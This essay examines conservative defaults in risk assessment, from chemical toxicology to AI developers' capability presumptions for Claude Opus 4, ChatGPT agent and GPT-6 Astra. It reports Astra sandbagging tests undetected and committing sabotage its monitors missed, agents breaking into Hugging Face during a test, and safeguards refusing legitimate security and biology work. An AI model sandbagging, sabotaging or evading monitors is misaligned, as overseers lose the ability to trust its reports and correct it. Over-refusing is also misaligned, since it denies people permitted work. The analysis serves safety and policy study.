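US regulators needed defaults because they had to set limits for chemicals that nobody could ethically test on people. They usually had to infer what low doses would do to humans from the results of giving rats high doses. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined these inferences in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It found about 50 points in a typical assessment where the science left several options open. It described a default as the option chosen as a matter of policy in the absence of data to the contrary, and it wanted agencies to write down their choices in advance.

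The best-known defaults are the two factors of ten used in toxicology. A toxicologist finds the highest dose that does animals no observable harm, divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and divides by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

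The Council's 1994 report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep its defaults, but to explain the scientific and policy reasons for each one and state what evidence would justify departing from it. The committee's members disagreed about how strong that evidence should be. Adam Finkel argued for keeping a plausible cautious assumption unless the case against it was very good, while Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted the agency to adopt the best current science more readily.

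The EPA had by then set aside one default for a group of chemicals. It normally presumes that a chemical which causes tumours in animals could do so in people. But some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that those rats make in large amounts and people do not. In 1991 the agency accepted that such tumours are weak evidence of human risk, provided laboratory evidence confirms the mechanism.

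A 1996 law on pesticides in food has all three parts of a default. The EPA must apply an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children, and its administrator may choose a different margin only if reliable data show that margin would be safe.

### Presuming abilities and doubting controls

For AI models, the most common default is to presume that a model has a dangerous ability unless tests rule it out. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU's code of practice, makes this presumption unusually explicit. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had each decided that their model might have reached a threshold for help with biological weapons. Under the draft, the imaginary developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached it too, unless later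 evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory, indicates otherwise. Laboratory studies cost far more than biology tests, so this presumption is much easier to establish than to overturn.

The matching default for controls is to give them no credit until someone has evidence that they work. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this default to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Benchmarks need their own controls because a misleading one can lead a company to deploy an unsafe model. The researchers listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures against them, then scored 26 benchmarks with a method called BenchRisk.

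BenchRisk starts every failure at a likelihood of 1.0, as if it were certain, and multiplies that by a severity between 0 and 1 to get the risk. One failure is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune a model to it. Its severity is 0.8, so its starting risk is also 0.8. If a benchmark restricts such runs, the likelihood of this failure is cut by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.24 and earns the benchmark about 0.6 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, earned those points, but WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, did not. All 26 benchmarks had significant remaining risk in at least one of the five areas scored.

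Treating every failure as certain at the start is a convention that makes a benchmark's authors supply the evidence, because a benchmark with no documented precautions gets no points. But experts judge how much each credit is worth, and reviewers award it after reading documents. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

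BenchRisk also multiplies credits together, so two measures that each halve a likelihood cut it to a quarter. This assumes that the measures fail independently. The database agent's estimate made the same assumption and was too low by a factor of three when one fault could disable both controls. An assessor who starts from the most cautious value can therefore still reach an optimistic estimate.

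### Upper bounds and safety margins

Once tests exist, an assessor can act on the upper confidence bound instead of the observed rate. Suppose the database company plants 100 destructive commands and its reviewers miss 10. The observed miss rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is about 16%, which raises the expected loss from $50,000 a year to about $82,000. (With no misses at all, the rule of three gives the bound.)

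OpenAI uses a different kind of upper bound for biology tests, because refusals can hide what a model knows. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports what the score would be if every refusal had been a correct answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, moving it above the 80% threshold.

Astra exceeded the thresholds on two of the other three tests under either rule, and OpenAI, as a precaution, treated it as having High biological capability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give about 86% on the 60-question test, if the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals.

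Counting refusals as correct answers keeps them from making a model's score too low, but the adjusted score could still understate the model's ability. OpenAI notes that its results are otherwise a lower bound on ability, because better prompting, further training or longer attempts might draw out more.

A safety margin, a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the limit, can cover errors that no test has measured. The EU's code of practice requires one, which should allow for models that become more capable after the assessment, assessments that understate the risk, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. METR's draft would set the margin according to how uncertain the assessment is.

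The database company estimates its expected loss at $50,000 and has a limit of $100,000, so its margin is a factor of two. That is just enough if the reviewers stop 80% of destructive commands instead of 90%, but too little to cover the shared fault that raises the expected loss to about $150,000. To choose a margin well, the company needs to consider which errors it might have made. A standard factor of two or ten would let it skip this step, but might be too small.

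### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is a more mathematical form of caution, developed for software in nuclear plants and other places where failure could kill people. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an assessor rarely knows enough to justify a complete prior, and so picks a convenient curve. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that curve, including the parts the assessor had no reason to believe.

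Their remedy is to ask the assessor only for beliefs the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question at hand.

Suppose the database company is 80% confident, from its reviewers' training records, that they miss at most 0.1% of destructive commands. It wants to claim that they miss at most 1%. They then stop all 300 planted commands. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, and the other 20% just above 1%, where bad reviewers have the best chance of passing the test. The company's confidence in its claim is then

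0.8 × 0.999³⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99³⁰⁰) ≈ 98%

If it had started with 50% confidence, it would have finished with about 94%. So even in the worst case, a modest amount of defensible knowledge supports a fairly strong claim.

The method becomes much more demanding when the assessor knows less. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how many times a program must work without failing before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle its next 46 tasks. The answer is 4,602 with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable.

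The assessor then keeps only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate (below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that) and assumes nothing about how the probability is spread within each range. Under the least favourable spread, this raises the number of successes the program needs about tenfold, to 46,861. That spread puts nearly all the probability at a failure rate of roughly 1 in 4,200, which is low enough that the program might pass a long test but high enough that it could fail in the next 46 tasks.

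The least favourable prior depends on the claim, so no prior is cautious for every purpose. If the assessor wants to be about 90% sure that the next 500 tasks will all succeed, the uniform prior still requires 4,602 successes, but the conservative method requires 49,322. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who instinctively picks a pessimistic-looking prior can reach an optimistic conclusion. The conservative method also assumes that failures are independent. Small departures from that assumption can change the results considerably, and the departure may be larger for a model that recognises some of its tests.

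### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic applied a conservative default when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy then required these protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but it could no longer rule out the need with Claude Opus 4 because the new model did clearly better on the main tests.

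The protections included filters for questions about weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes it hard to steal a file as large as a model unnoticed. Anthropic said it would keep testing, and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It thus stated its presumption and what would overturn it, and implied that Anthropic itself would decide. The default also let the company improve the protections before it was certain it needed them. But it did not ensure that they covered everyone, and the filters did not run on Anthropic's contractors' platforms for the next eleven months.

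OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the product as High in biology but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It did no better than earlier models on virology problems and scored below the expert baseline on two other tests. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Experts who tried it thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

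OpenAI's main reason was that its models had been approaching the threshold in small steps. Each new model looked only slightly more capable than the last, so a company that considered only the latest step could judge every step insignificant and still cross the threshold. Five successive gains of 10%, for instance, compound to 61%. A default avoids this problem because it depends on the model's distance from the threshold rather than its gain since the last release.

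Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a precaution that other developers should copy. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way. *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had put the required security controls in place. If nobody can verify the controls that a default requires, outsiders know only that the company says it is being careful.

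### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2026 decisions about GPT-6 Astra are the fullest public example of a conservative default in use, because the company announced the presumption, the finding and the release separately.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, its then-unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. A model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

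OpenAI then acted as though Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI had recent cause for concern, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some of its largest training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve security.

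On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. According to the system card, the company's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it broke through the protections of a widely used browser, in a build that turned out to lack some of the public version's defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

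Outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used the lack of a successful attack to justify choosing the lower level, but did not.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The model refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found several new jailbreaks in its own searches and added defences against them. It also restricted the most advanced security work to approved users.

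OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. In experiments that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. According to the system card, the monitor for unauthorised actions runs at the same time as the model, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the work.

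OpenAI thus applied a conservative default to Astra's abilities but not to its safeguards. In August, being unable to rule out a dangerous ability was enough to trigger action. In September, OpenAI had to believe that the safeguards were sufficient, but did not have to rule out that they would fail. Some difference is unavoidable, because nobody can rule out every failure, and requiring it would prevent every release. But OpenAI could have stated the highest failure rate it would accept and released the model once the upper bound on the safeguards' failure rate was below that.

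Astra's ability to underperform also weakens the evidence about abilities that OpenAI judged it to lack. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra was Critical in biology, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, and 0.45 against 0.75 on another test. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and the scores lower bounds, so the gap has to serve as a safety margin, and the gap of 0.072 on the first test may be too small. However, the underperformance appeared when researchers pushed for it, and Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor in OpenAI's other tests.

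### What a non-significant result does to a default

METR's draft and OpenAI's system card mention laboratory studies as evidence that could change how a developer treats a model's biological abilities. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest such study so far. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

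The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial does not show that the models failed to help, and it does not justify dropping the presumption about Opus 4, because the interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of success. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A 90% chance would require roughly 900 participants.

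The result is still modest evidence that AI makes no difference rather than doubling the odds of success. If one gives each hypothesis the success rate that fits it best, the data are about 2.4 times as probable under the first as under the second. An assessor who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of no difference at about 70%.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit from AI. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they tended to get further through each task even when they didn't finish. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

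Whether this evidence is enough to replace a default depends on how much help the default assumes. Both intervals lie well below five, so a developer who had assumed that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed could drop that assumption for these models, but one who had assumed a doubling could not. Thresholds that refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help don't specify an amount, so readers who are worried about the risk and readers who aren't can both cite the trial in support.

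Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not work outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A determined person would have more time and practice, and perhaps a better model. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that high benchmark scores translate directly into laboratory skill, but it is much weaker evidence about Astra, which OpenAI released a year later.

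### How cautious steps compound

Several cautious assumptions can combine into an extreme one. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. An assessor who uses the 95th percentile for every factor gets a risk estimate 1,000 times the median risk. Because all three factors are unlikely to be that high at once, the 95th percentile of the risk is only about 54 times the median.

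For *n* equally spread factors, the product of their 95th percentiles is 1.645 × √*n* standard deviations above the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale. With three factors, that is 2.85 standard deviations, or the 99.8th percentile.

| Factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Percentile actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the median | 10 times | 95th |
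| 2 | 100 times | 26 times | 99.0th |
| 3 | 1,000 times | 54 times | 99.8th |
| 5 | 100,000 times | 172 times | 99.99th |

The assessor may believe the final figure has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low, but with three factors the chance is about 1 in 450. The figure is also far above the mean, and the mean here is about 19 times the median.

An assessor can avoid the problem by combining the full distributions first and applying caution once, at the end. This requires some idea of whether the factors are independent, and a distribution for each factor, which someone who relies on defaults may not have. If one misunderstanding would make all three estimates wrong, multiplying their 95th percentiles can give a result close to the 95th percentile of the product. The errors could well be connected in this way for a model that hides its abilities, conceals its reasoning and evades its monitors,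 and multiplying cautious values would then overstate the risk much less than in the table.

### Distorted comparisons and hidden values

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the best-known case against conservative estimates in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). They argued, among other things, that estimates are more cautious for some risks than for others, so a regulator who compares them may choose the more dangerous option.

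Suppose a company must choose between an old model and a new one. It expects criminals to successfully misuse the old model 20 times a year and, after years of experience with it, puts the upper bound at 25. It expects 12 successful misuses a year with the new model but, knowing less about it, puts the upper bound at 60. If the company compares upper bounds, it will keep the old model and should expect eight more successful misuses a year than with the new one.

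The company could avoid this error by comparing the averages and using the upper bounds only for other questions, such as whether either model could exceed an absolute limit. But the averages must account for uncertainty. If 12 is only a best guess, the new model's wider range of possibilities could raise its true average above 20, and the cautious choice would be correct.

A default also contains a value judgement, because somebody has decided how to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm. If a missed danger costs *L* and an unnecessary precaution costs *C*, it makes sense to act when the probability of danger exceeds

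C / (C + L)

A company that considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a needless precaution should take the precaution once the probability of danger reaches 5%. If it considers the missed danger 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. "We cannot rule it out" could describe either probability, or 40%, so readers can't tell from it which weighting the company used. For much the same reason, the National Research Council wanted agencies to explain the policy behind each default. A company could do this by publishing its best estimate next to the cautious one and explaining the gap.

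### Defaults that give way

A conservative default restrains a company only as long as the company keeps it. Anthropic, which applied one to Opus 4, has since dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements when a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Neither policy proves bad faith, but a company usually has the strongest motive to abandon a default when it is most burdensome, which may also be when the risk is greatest.

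Provisional language can also weaken a commitment when a company's other duties begin only after a formal finding, because taking a precaution can let the company postpone both the finding and the duties. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing an earlier promise. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking it, because the company had treated Opus 4 as if it needed ASL-3 protections without determining that it did. The simplest solution is to make every duty begin when the company presumes the protections are needed.

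The three company decisions are also a weak test of resolve, because Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra all went on sale. The default determined which safeguards each developer used, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. A law such as the one on pesticides is harder to abandon than a company's own default, because the agency that applies it cannot repeal it. A company can make its default harder to abandon by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for sales and by announcing in advance what evidence would change the decision.

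### The victims of caution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general rule of precaution gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is certain to be safe protects some patients but lets others die of the disease. People tend to notice the patients who were protected more than those who died.

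Astra's safeguards have drawbacks of this kind. Security staff often need to write a small working attack to check whether a flaw in their own software is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards, compared with 92% for the version for approved defenders. A hospital's security team without approval might therefore be unable to confirm a flaw that an attacker with another model has already found. In biology, SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded version refused 83% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

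A default that counts only the harm from misuse will always favour more refusals. Adding the harm from refusing legitimate research may not change that, because one engineered epidemic could outweigh a very large number of delayed experiments. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes, provided that people consider the downsides of those precautions. Giving approved users wider access reduces the downsides, but the developer has to decide whom to trust, and a criminal who steals an approved account gets the same access.
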